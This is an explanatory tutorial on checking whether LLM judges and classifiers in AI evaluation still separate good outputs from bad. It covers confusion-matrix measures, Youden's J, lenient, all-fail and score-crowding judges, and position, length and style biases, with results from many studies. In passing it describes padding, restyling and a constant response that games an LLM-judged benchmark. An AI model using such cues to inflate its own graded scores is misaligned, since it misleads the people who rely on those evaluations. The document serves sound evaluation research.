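# Checking that learned judges and classifiers still tell classes apart in AI evaluation

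## What learned judges do in an evaluation and how their accuracy is measured

Testers evaluate an AI system by giving it a set of items, collecting the outputs and turning each output into a number. If the right answer is a single letter or figure, a few lines of code can score the output by comparing strings. That doesn't work for essays, medical advice or refusals, because many different wordings may be equally good, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. So testers often have a second model do the grading. A *judge* is any learned model whose verdict serves as a measurement. The most common kind is a large language model (LLM) with a grading prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge" and also calls the grader an "autograder".

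A learned judge can fail by losing discrimination, which means that its verdicts no longer depend on whether the output is good or bad, even though they are still in the right format. Following one output from the system under test to the final score helps show how this fault can go unnoticed.

### From an output to a score

UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a typical method, used in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Inspect fills a template with the question, the answer from the model under evaluation and a criterion, for example that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. It sends this to a grader model and tells it to reason in writing, then finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Inspect then uses a search pattern to extract the last grade from the grader's text. It counts C as 1 and I as 0 (testers can also allow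 partial credit, worth 0.5 by default) and averages the scores over all items. If the tester doesn't name a grader, the model under evaluation grades its own answers.

Inspect reports this average as "accuracy", which can be confusing. The average is the tested system's score, as graded by the judge. The judge's own accuracy is how often its verdicts are right, and Inspect cannot compute that from the verdicts alone.

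Other learned models can fill the same role as an LLM judge. A *classifier* has learned fixed classes from labelled examples, and safety teams use classifiers to sort text into harmful and harmless. Its standard is in its trained weights, whereas an LLM judge's standard is largely in the prompt, which a tester can quickly rewrite. A *discriminator* is a classifier that tells two sources apart, such as human and machine writing. A *reward model* gives an answer a number for quality, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use that number to train another model. In practice, the same judge can be used for both evaluation and training. OpenAI's *Graders* describes graders that return a grade from 0 to 1 and are used for both evaluation and fine-tuning, in a service that OpenAI is now deprecating.

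Judges also differ in the form of their verdicts. The simplest verdict is yes or no. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) instructed their judge models to answer with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". A graded score, say from 1 to 10, carries more information, and a tester can always convert it to yes or no by setting a pass mark. Other judges compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is the format of most preference data.

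### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A judge's accuracy is measured on a *calibration set*, which is a set of outputs with trusted labels, usually from people. Comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels gives four counts, which form the *confusion matrix*. If "acceptable" is the positive class, a true positive (TP) is an acceptable output that the judge passes, and a false negative (FN) is an acceptable output that it fails. A true negative (TN) is an unacceptable output that the judge fails, and a false positive (FP) is an unacceptable output that it passes.

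Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are acceptable and 100 are not. One judge passes every output. A second judge passes 85% of the acceptable outputs and fails 80% of the unacceptable ones.

| Measure | Formula | Judge that passes everything | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP, FN | counts | 900, 0 | 765, 135 |
| TN, FP | counts | 0, 100 | 80, 20 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
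| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 0.900 | 0.845 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.947 | 0.908 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.500 | 0.825 |
| Youden's J | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| AUC | P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(tie) | 0.500 | 0.825 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | 0.00 | 0.43 |

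The useless judge, which passes every output, scores higher than the selective judge on both accuracy and F1. It is right nine times in ten because nine in ten outputs are acceptable. The selective judge scores lower because the 135 acceptable outputs it wrongly fails reduce its scores more than the 80 bad outputs it catches raise them.

F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR, also called recall, and *precision*, the share of passed outputs that are acceptable, or TP / (TP + FP). F1 doesn't count true negatives, so its value depends on which class is called "positive". If "unacceptable" becomes the positive class and every verdict stays the same, the F1 of the judge that passes everything drops from 0.947 to 0 and the selective judge gets 0.508, so their ranking reverses.

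AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, is the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The curve plots TPR against the false positive rate (FPR, which is 1 − TNR) for every possible pass mark. With yes/no verdicts there is only one pass mark, and AUC equals balanced accuracy. With graded scores the two can differ widely. If every acceptable output scores 9, every unacceptable one scores 7 and the pass mark is 6, AUC is 1 but J is 0, because everything passes. AUC measures how well the scores could separate the classes under a well-placed pass mark, not how well the pass mark in use separates them.

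Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement between two raters for the agreement expected from their verdict rates alone, so it can be low even when raw agreement is high. The selective judge passes 785 of the 1,000 outputs. If its verdicts were unrelated to the labels, the two would still agree on 0.9 × 0.785 + 0.1 × 0.215 = 0.728 of the items. Observed agreement is 0.845, so kappa is (0.845 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.43. For the judge that passes everything, observed and expected agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

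But kappa also changes with the mix of classes, even when TPR and TNR stay the same. The same selective judge's kappa rises to 0.65 on a set with 500 acceptable and 500 unacceptable outputs, and falls to about 0.08 on a set with 990 acceptable and 10 unacceptable. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an earlier version of their paper, then replaced it with Scott's pi, citing well-documented theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi is a related measure that computes expected agreement from the two raters' pooled verdict rates.

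### Choosing a judge by J

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using Youden's J to choose between judges. It considers a developer who wants to know which of several models breaks a rule more often, or completes more tasks, and needs the judge that will show the difference. The paper sets three requirements for a measure: it should not change with the mix of classes in the calibration set, it should not depend on which class is called "positive", and it should reward correct verdicts on both classes. Accuracy fails the first requirement and F1 fails all three. J meets all of them, and the difference a judge measures between two models is J times the true difference.

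J runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the verdict carries no information about the class. A negative J means the judge is systematically wrong, so reversing its verdicts would make it useful. On the ROC plot, J is the vertical distance between the judge's point and the chance diagonal. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend it for reports because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1. However, a balanced accuracy of 0.6 looks passable but corresponds to a J of only 0.2.

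In one case from real safety work, two judges looked for violations (the positive class) in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. The first judge had a TPR of 0.76 and a TNR of 0.85; the second had a TPR of 0.57 and a TNR of 0.92. The second judge scored higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), F1, and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes). The first judge scored higher on J (0.61 to 0.49).

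Whether the first judge is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. It caught 16 more violations than the second and raised 64 more false alarms. J divides misses by 83 and false alarms by 917, so one missed violation lowers it about as much as eleven false alarms. Nobody chose that ratio; it comes from the class sizes. It is defensible for comparing models but might be quite wrong for a filter that blocks users' messages. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the two error rates alongside J.

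They tested the argument with a simulation that doesn't assume J is the right criterion. In each of 100,000 runs, they drew three judges with random error rates and five models with random violation rates, used each measure to pick a judge, and checked whether that judge best recovered the true order of the models. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge in 75.2% of runs, macro-F1 in 70.7%, accuracy in 67.5% and F1 in 61.7%. The ordering of the measures is probably sound, but the size of the gaps is harder to apply in practice. The simulated judges had error rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half the judges were worse than chance, and few people would shortlist such a judge. The argument also holds only if a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, which isn't true if, for example, it favours text from its own model family.

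Plain accuracy is enough for judges that choose between two answers, because evaluators can put the better answer first in half the pairs. The classes are then equal in size, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0.5.

### The same verdict again, and the right verdict

All of these measures need labels, which are expensive. It is cheaper to ask the judge the same question twice and check whether its verdicts agree, but this tests only *reliability*. It does not test *validity*, which is whether the verdict follows the thing that the evaluation is meant to measure. For reproducible grading, UK AISI advises setting the grader's temperature (the parameter that controls randomness in its output) to 0. This makes verdicts more repeatable but does not make them more likely to be correct.

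A judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable in the sense that its verdict stays the same across repetitions, rewordings and orders of presentation, but only because nothing in the input affects it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore propose two measures. Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict, such as a change of formatting. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that does change the correct verdict. A constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. At settings where S was at least 0.90, the judges averaged 0.945 on S and 0.319 on R, so their verdicts were stable but missed most of the changes that should have altered them. This is a rather subtle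 property, and judges may well do better on coarser ones.

Chen and colleagues also claim that no single summary of S and R can separate a valid judge from a broken one, but their proof supports something weaker. With equal weights, a constant judge and a judge that flips its verdict after any edit both average exactly 0.5, so a pass mark above 0.5 excludes both. However, a single figure doesn't show which kind of fault a judge has. J has the same limitation. A judge with a TPR of 0.99 and a TNR of 0.30 has a J of 0.29, and so does a judge with the rates swapped, but the two need opposite repairs.

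More elaborate reliability statistics don't remove the need for labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistent a test's items are with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 science answers against ten-point checklists, and the answers were constructed so that every correct verdict was known in advance. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts, so it barely distinguished the judge from a flawless grader. In simulations at the judge's measured error rate, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels showed that it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were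 present, which gives a TNR of about 0.90 and a TPR of 0.999.

A judge's validity also depends on what it is used for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues for assessing validity and reliability in context. A J measured on trivia answers is poor evidence of how accurately the same model judges medical advice.

### Why nothing looks wrong

Evaluation software catches some failures. If Inspect cannot find a grade in the grader's text, it marks the item as unscored and leaves it out of the average. But it checks only the form of the grade, so it accepts a C even if the grader's verdict had nothing to do with the answer. The judge that passes everything therefore produces 1,000 valid grades, no errors and a score of 1.00. Because the verdicts do not vary, the standard error printed beside the score is 0, which makes the score look precise.

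A perfect score might make somebody suspicious, but the score of a judge that passes outputs at random 90% of the time would not. This judge's J is also 0. On the example's 1,000 outputs, it reports a pass rate of about 0.90, which happens to match the true share of acceptable outputs, while the selective judge reports 0.785. On a worse system, with 600 acceptable outputs in 1,000, the random judge would still report about 0.90, and the log would contain the same mixture of well-formed passes and fails.

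## Judges that give nearly every item the same verdict

A *degenerate* judge gives all or nearly all items the same verdict, whatever their class. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that if a judge passes everything, the system under test scores 1 whatever its true accuracy. Few real judges go that far, but one might pass 95% of items, fail 95%, or give nearly every answer an 8 out of 10. Its usefulness then depends on whether the few exceptions follow the quality of the outputs.

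### Passing almost everything

The most detailed measurement of this leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. The judging prompt told them to list the student's mistakes and compare the program with a corrected version before classifying the comments, and it included a worked example. So a careless prompt probably doesn't explain the leniency.

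People labelled the comments from six of the 14 writers. A comment was valid if it identified a problem, suggested a fix or added something harmless, such as an explanation of the code. It was invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program. By the paper's counts, 453 of the 5,973 labelled comments (about 7.6%) were invalid.

Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments (their TPR) but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (their TNR). AICET, the National University of Singapore group that ran the study, calls this "rubber-stamping" on its project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% has a J of 0.21. It is about 91% accurate on this mix of comments, slightly below the 92% that a judge would get by passing everything.

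Gemini 2.5-Pro was an exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid comments but passing only 83.8% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues present it as another unreliable judge, but its J is 0.37, so it separates the classes better than a typical judge in the study. On this mix, where 92% of comments are valid, it would still give a less accurate score than the lenient judge, because it would pass about 81% of all comments while the lenient judge would pass about 94%. The lenient judge comes closer only because nearly all the comments are valid. If half the comments were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, the lenient judge would pass 86% and Gemini 2.5-Pro 65%.

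Jain and colleagues tried taking the majority vote of all 14 judges. The largest error in a writer's estimated share of valid comments fell only from 17.6 percentage points, for the worst single judge, to 14.8. Part of this error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or unreadable. A comment needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so every missing vote counted against it. After the researchers repaired the labels and matched up slightly altered text, the missing share fell to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

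The repair did not remove the leniency, and the majority vote still caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. Voting helps when most judges are right about most items, but most of these judges missed most invalid comments. If each of the 14 judges independently caught one invalid comment in four, at least seven would flag the same invalid comment only about 4% of the time, so the vote would do worse than a single judge. In fact, the judges' errors overlapped heavily. About 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent.

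Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, passed 95.5% of the valid ones and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. They chose the threshold of four using human labels for the same six writers, so the error on new writers could well be higher.

The gain in discrimination is also smaller than the gain in the score. With a J of 0.26, the veto passes 69% of the invalid comments. On this mix of valid and invalid comments, the invalid comments it passes add about 5.2 points to the score and the valid comments it rejects subtract about 4.2, so the two errors nearly cancel. They would no longer do so for a writer with many more invalid comments.

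The researchers' other method corrects the average rather than the individual verdicts. If g is the true share of a writer's comments that are valid, a judge should pass a share equal to g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR). Fourteen writers and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates, from which a regression estimates 42 unknowns: a g for each writer, and a TPR and TNR for each judge. The regression penalizes estimates that depart from rates that people have measured, and it weights the penalty on TNR ten times as heavily as the penalty on TPR.

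With no human labels, the regression had an error of 15.8 points, because the pass rates alone don't show that the judges are lenient. With labels for one writer, its error matched that of the best veto, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points. Fitting on five of the six writers left only one to test on, so the 1.2-point error comes from six tests of one writer each. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer.

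An error of 1.2 points is small, but it is too large for the method to reliably rank four of the six writers, whose true shares were all between 92.8% and 93.5%. Labelling five of the writers also took about 200 hours. And a teacher can't tell from a corrected average which comments are wrong.

These results come from one task and from models that developers have since replaced. Newer judges do much better on a more clear-cut task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs on classifying responses as accurate or not. The designs were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst was right 92.7% of the time. Even so, on a subset of near-agreement items, some models made only false-positive errors and others only false-negative ones. The leniency rate on these items was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

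Many judges are also lenient when evaluating agents that operate a computer. *OSReward* (2026) found a large cluster of judges that accepted almost everything, including failed tasks, and a smaller strict cluster that included GPT-5.2. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as finished. Telling the judge to check explicitly that the task is complete might be a simple fix, but the paper does not test it.

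Rare bad outputs are hard for people to spot as well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, asked both language models and crowdworkers to pick out low-quality texts. Both found it difficult, and the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models also agreed better with developers' careful judgments than panels of cheaper models did. So replacing a lenient judge with crowdworkers may not help much. (Training can also produce a judge that always says yes, by a different route.)

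### Failing almost everything

A strict judge can understate a model's score and still tell good answers from bad ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%, mainly because it failed answers that were correct but underspecified. Its TPR was 0.85 and its TNR was 0.97, which gives a J of 0.82.

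A judge that fails nearly everything without good reason is harder to recognise, because catching every bad output looks like rigour. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GridWM-Judge to expose such judges. It tests whether vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, can tell if an agent in a simple grid world completed its task.

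Each test starts with a successful run, in which the agent might fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The simulator then changes one thing in the world, such as removing the goal, and replays the same actions, so the run fails. The judge sees selected frames from a run and answers whether the agent succeeded. The simulator determines the outcome, so nobody has to label the runs by hand.

Zhang and colleagues flag two kinds of degenerate judge:

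- A judge is *all-fail* if it accepts fewer than 10% of the successful runs.
- A judge is *success-biased* if it accepts more than 90% of the successful runs and also more than 90% of the failed ones.

They also count how often a judge gets both halves of a pair right, accepting the successful run and rejecting its failed twin. They showed the frames in two formats, either combined into one storyboard image or sent as separate images. Six of the ten models gave these results:

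| Judge | Successes accepted (storyboard / separate) | Pairs right (storyboard / separate) | Flag (storyboard / separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% / 6% | 6% / 6% | all-fail / all-fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% / 12% | 6% / 12% | all-fail / none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% / 59% | 0% / 53% | all-fail / none |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% / 67% | 0% / 0% | success-biased / none |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% / 0% | 0% / 0% | none / all-fail |
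| Qwen3-235B | 67% / 67% | 0% / 0% | none / none |

GPT-5.4 gave every successful run the same verdict in both formats, for a consistency score of 1.000, but only because it rejected nearly all of them. When Zhang and colleagues included the failed runs, its consistency fell to 0.66, so changing the format did alter some of its verdicts.

These percentages come from at most 18 pairs of runs per format. GPT-5.4's 6% is one run out of 18, which has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 27%, so the true rate could be well above the 10% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer flagged as all-fail because it accepted two runs instead of one.

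The changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B are much too large to dismiss in that way, but the packaging of the images may not have caused them, because the two formats also differed in prompt wording and run conditions. Across the ten models, the difference between formats in pairs judged correctly was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

In a larger test of 442 pairs from ten environment configurations, GPT-5.4 accepted 52% of the successful runs and rejected 63% of the failed ones, so it no longer met the all-fail criterion. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a rise from one in 18 to more than half. The small test used only three environments, which may have been unusually hard for GPT-5.4. It was still a poor judge on the larger set, with a J of about 0.15.

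Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not flagged in one format, accepted only 4% of the successful runs in the larger test and rejected 99% of the failed ones. Resampling the pairs gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.3% for that acceptance rate, and resampling whole environments widens it to 0.9% to 10.7%. Sonnet 4.6 is therefore very probably an all-fail judge on this material, though the strength of this tendency depends on which environments a tester includes.

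The criteria have gaps. They didn't flag Qwen3-235B, which accepted two-thirds of the successful runs in both formats. But it didn't get a single pair right, so whenever it accepted a successful run it also accepted the failed twin, and its J can't have been above 0. The all-fail criterion doesn't use the failed runs, so a judge that rejected every success and accepted every failure would get the all-fail label, even though reversing its verdicts would make it perfect.

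The share of pairs judged correctly can also be misleading, because a judge that tosses a coin for each run gets both runs right in a quarter of the pairs. GPT-5.4's 31% on the larger set is close to the 33% expected from its acceptance rates on successful and failed runs if its verdicts on the two runs in a pair were independent. Comparing those two acceptance rates directly avoids this problem, and for such pairs the difference between them is J.

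Small samples can reverse a diagnosis. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge an additional, successful reference run to make the objective clear. Qwen3-32B accepted none of the successful runs in a set of 12 pairs, but accepted every run, successful or failed, in a set of 432. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a parsing fault might explain why no successful runs were accepted in the smaller set.

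Some of the failures began with misreading the images. For 98 groups of runs, the researchers replaced the images with a written list of facts about what had happened, leaving out the objective and the outcome. GPT-5.4 then judged 77% of pairs correctly, up from 47%. A good part of its trouble was therefore in reading the images or working out the objective, which a tester who saw only its verdicts on images might mistake for an inability to judge success.

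### Crowding scores together

Judges that give graded scores can also lose information by using only a small part of the scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from a mock Thai bar examination, in which three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Under the official rules, graders place each answer in one of eight tiers according to its conclusion and reasoning, then pick a score within that tier's range, in half-point steps.

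Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. On a larger set of 150 answers, it occasionally used 1.5 and 5.5 too. All four values are midpoints of tier ranges, so the model may have been choosing a tier and then giving its midpoint. Since a pass requires about half marks, the scale had in effect become pass or fail. The judge's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Its scores still correlated with those of the three examiners, at 0.29 to 0.49, but they couldn't separate a middling answer from a weak or a good one.

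GPT-5.4 Mini scored almost everything high. Its average on the 150 answers was 6.39, while Akarajaradwong and colleagues reported averages between 4.6 and 5.1 for the other raters. Its justifications repeatedly identified the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still awarded the tier for good reasoning because the final conclusion was right. Its scores correlated at −0.21 with one examiner's, −0.28 with another's and 0.28 with the third's.

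With only 15 answers, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.34, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Mini ranked answers backwards. The examiners also disagreed with each other about three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 and the others gave 6 to 8, because the rules don't cover that omission. GPT-5.4 Mini gave them 7.5 or 8, which was high but not far from most examiners' scores.

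Crowding is common enough that testers should expect some. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that a judge given a five-point scale may effectively use only three points. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often scored the answers people preferred above 8 out of 10, and the answers people rejected only slightly lower. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

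Those figures look worse than chance because they count every tie as a failure. A judge that ties on most pairs and is usually right on the rest gets a very low strict figure but an AUC above 0.5. The ties also make the judge more vulnerable to noise. When the researchers drew ten scores for the same response, at least one score in five differed from the most frequent one. If good and bad answers typically differ by less than a point, this random variation can easily reverse their order.

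Scores can also crowd towards the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examined this in clinical scoring, where it is most harmful at the ends of the scale because screening decisions often depend on recognising extreme cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found that judges gave the weakest fifth of essays from Brazil's ENEM examination 62 points more than people did, on a 1,000-point scale, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Of the audit's four other essay sets, two showed the same compression, one showed none and one showed the opposite.

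Compression differs from *severity*, which is how far a judge's scores are above or below people's on average. On the same ENEM essays, the 11 judges ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Noise in the human scores also causes some apparent compression. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a second human rater's score rose by only about half a level for each level of the first rater's. The judges in that paper still compressed the scale. One judge came within one level of the human label on 64.3% of ratings, compared with 98.2% between two human raters.

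### A misplaced threshold or lost discrimination

Crowded scores can still be useful if the small differences between them follow quality. Suppose a judge scores ten good answers and ten bad ones. It gives eight of the good answers a 9 and the other two an 8. It gives three of the bad answers a 9 and the other seven an 8. Whether this judge looks lenient, useful or impossibly strict depends on the pass mark:

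| Pass mark | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The AUC doesn't depend on the pass mark. Of the 100 possible pairs of a good answer and a bad one, the good answer scores higher in 56 and ties in 38, so the AUC is 0.56 + 0.38 / 2 = 0.75. The scores already partly separated good answers from bad ones, and moving the pass mark from 5 to 9 lets the verdicts reflect that. If the judge had given all 20 answers a 9, the AUC would be 0.5, J would be 0 at every pass mark, and no adjustment of the scores could separate the good answers from the bad ones.

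On the 15 shared Thai essay answers, GPT-5.5 Pro was even more generous than GPT-5.4 Mini, averaging about 7.4 against 6.7. But its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with one examiner's scores, while GPT-5.4 Mini's had a correlation of −0.21 with the same examiner's. Raising the pass mark or subtracting a constant would correct much of GPT-5.5 Pro's generosity, but it would do little for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose scores barely followed that examiner's ordering.

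The minority veto also changes the threshold for rejecting a comment. A majority vote rejects a comment when at least seven of the 14 judges flag it as invalid, while the veto requires only four flags. Rejecting at a single flag would catch about 74% of the invalid comments, but it could also reject up to 42% of the valid ones. The remaining 26% of invalid comments got no flags, like most of the valid comments, so no threshold can separate these two groups.

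The threshold of a single judge that answers only yes or no is implicit in the model and the prompt, so a tester who wants to change it has to ask for a graded score or rewrite the instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that longer and more detailed prompts almost always made judges stricter. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one, while the amount of reasoning the model did made no difference.

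Rewriting the prompt can help a judge separate the classes better as well as shift its threshold. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests with a reference run, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly whether a run had succeeded, and it accepted 26% of the successful runs and rejected 94% of the failed ones. When they asked for a structured verdict, it accepted 69% and rejected 82%, and J rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Much of its apparent inability to recognise success therefore depended on the prompt.

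Asking GPT-5.4 for a structured rationale instead of a direct answer mostly made it stricter. It accepted 45% of successful runs, down from 83%, and rejected 88% of failed ones, up from 54%. J fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.33.

Choosing a new threshold or prompt requires labelled items, and a tester who picks the best of several on a small set will overestimate the improvement. In the example with 20 answers, J would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 if one more of the bad answers had scored 9. The tester should therefore choose the threshold or prompt on one labelled set and measure J on another.

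## Judges that respond to position, style or length instead of quality

A judge's verdicts can vary from item to item and still carry little information about quality, because the judge may be sorting answers by another feature, such as length. Suppose 80 of 100 good answers in a calibration set are long, but only 30 of 100 bad ones are. A judge that passes every long answer and fails every short one has a TPR of 0.8, a TNR of 0.7 and a J of 0.5. Then a developer trains a new model to write at length, and 80% of its bad answers are long, the same share as its good ones. The same judge now passes 80% of both classes, so its J is 0.

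Length is a *cue*, a feature that often accompanies quality without being part of it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports results consistent with a judge relying on cues. The smallest judge tested, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the better answer in 77.9% of pairs from PandaLM, a broad set of ordinary comparisons, but in only 46.3% of pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark. Qwen3-32B, a model almost 20 times as large, scored 76.9% and 67.8%, so the small model looked worse only on LLMBar. The small model's drop doesn't prove that it relied on cues, because LLMBar may be harder. Proving that would require changing the cue while keeping quality the same.

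### Swapping the order

For judges that compare two answers, order is the easiest cue to isolate. The tester shows the same two answers in both orders and counts the *position-flip rate*, the share of pairs where the winning answer changes. Repeating the question in one order won't reveal the problem, since a judge with a strong position bias can still give consistent results. A judge that always picks the first answer flips on every pair, but one that picks at random also flips on half of them. The tester therefore also needs to count separately the flips where the judge picked the answer shown first both times and those where it picked the one shown second, since random variation produces the two about equally.

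Yang and colleagues audited eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On LLMBar's 419 pairs, the flip rate was 0.320 for Qwen3-1.7B and between 0.117 and 0.147 for the MiniMax models. Accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges.

Part of that correlation follows from arithmetic. When a verdict flips with the order of the responses, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% on that pair. A flip rate of f therefore limits accuracy over both orders to at most 1 − f/2.

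The same arithmetic suggests that order wasn't the main problem for Qwen3-1.7B. If its accuracy of 46.3% holds over both orders, it averaged 50% on the pairs where its verdict flipped and about 45% on the rest. Its stable verdicts were no better than chance, and something other than position must have decided them.

Randomising the order of the two answers stops a position preference from favouring one system. But on pairs where the judge's verdict depends on the order, the result is then random, which pulls the measured win rate towards 50%. MiniMax's newest release, M2.7, changes its verdict when the order is swapped on 14.7% of the LLMBar pairs.

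### Padding and restyling

To isolate the effect of length, a tester adds words that contribute nothing and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, innocuous string. The length bias rate fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models, in line with the fall in position flips.

Judges that score one answer at a time can show a smaller effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers from nine benchmarks. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of about 0.16 points on a 1-to-10 scale. A shift this small could still reverse many comparisons if the judge's scores are close together.

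Some benchmarks adjust the final score for length, but this doesn't correct for any other cue. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same response to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM-judged benchmark, and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

Style is harder to isolate because restyling an answer can also change its content. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, dealt with this in three steps when they built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 cues:

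- They started from pairs of answers in which people had already preferred one.
- For cues of style and length, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one, for example by giving the worse answer bold text and headings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each rewritten pair, and the researchers discarded pairs where it no longer agreed with the human preference.

The last step left 291 of 500 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. Some of the discarded pairs had presumably changed in quality. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a judge, and the added cue may have biased its verdict on others. Those pairs would probably have biased other judges too, so the benchmark may understate how sensitive judges are to these cues.

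### Twelve cues and eighteen judges

JudgeBiasBench also covers position, citations, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail, gender and race. Two more cues change only the prompt around the answers. One is a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and the other is a phrase between the answers that suggests second thoughts. Zhou and colleagues measured the *Bias Sensitivity Rate* (BSR), which is the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The rate excludes pairs that the judge got wrong before the change, so its inability to assess them isn't counted as bias.

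The study covered 18 judges, none newer than 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall BSR, 10.2%, but its BSR was 22.1% for formatting and 19.5% for the claimed majority. Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging, reached 61.9% for formatting, 73.8% for length and 75.1% for concrete detail.

A test set that always puts the better answer first can overstate a judge's accuracy. In the position test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 83.0% of pairs in that order, but it got 52.8% of those same pairs wrong when the better answer came second.

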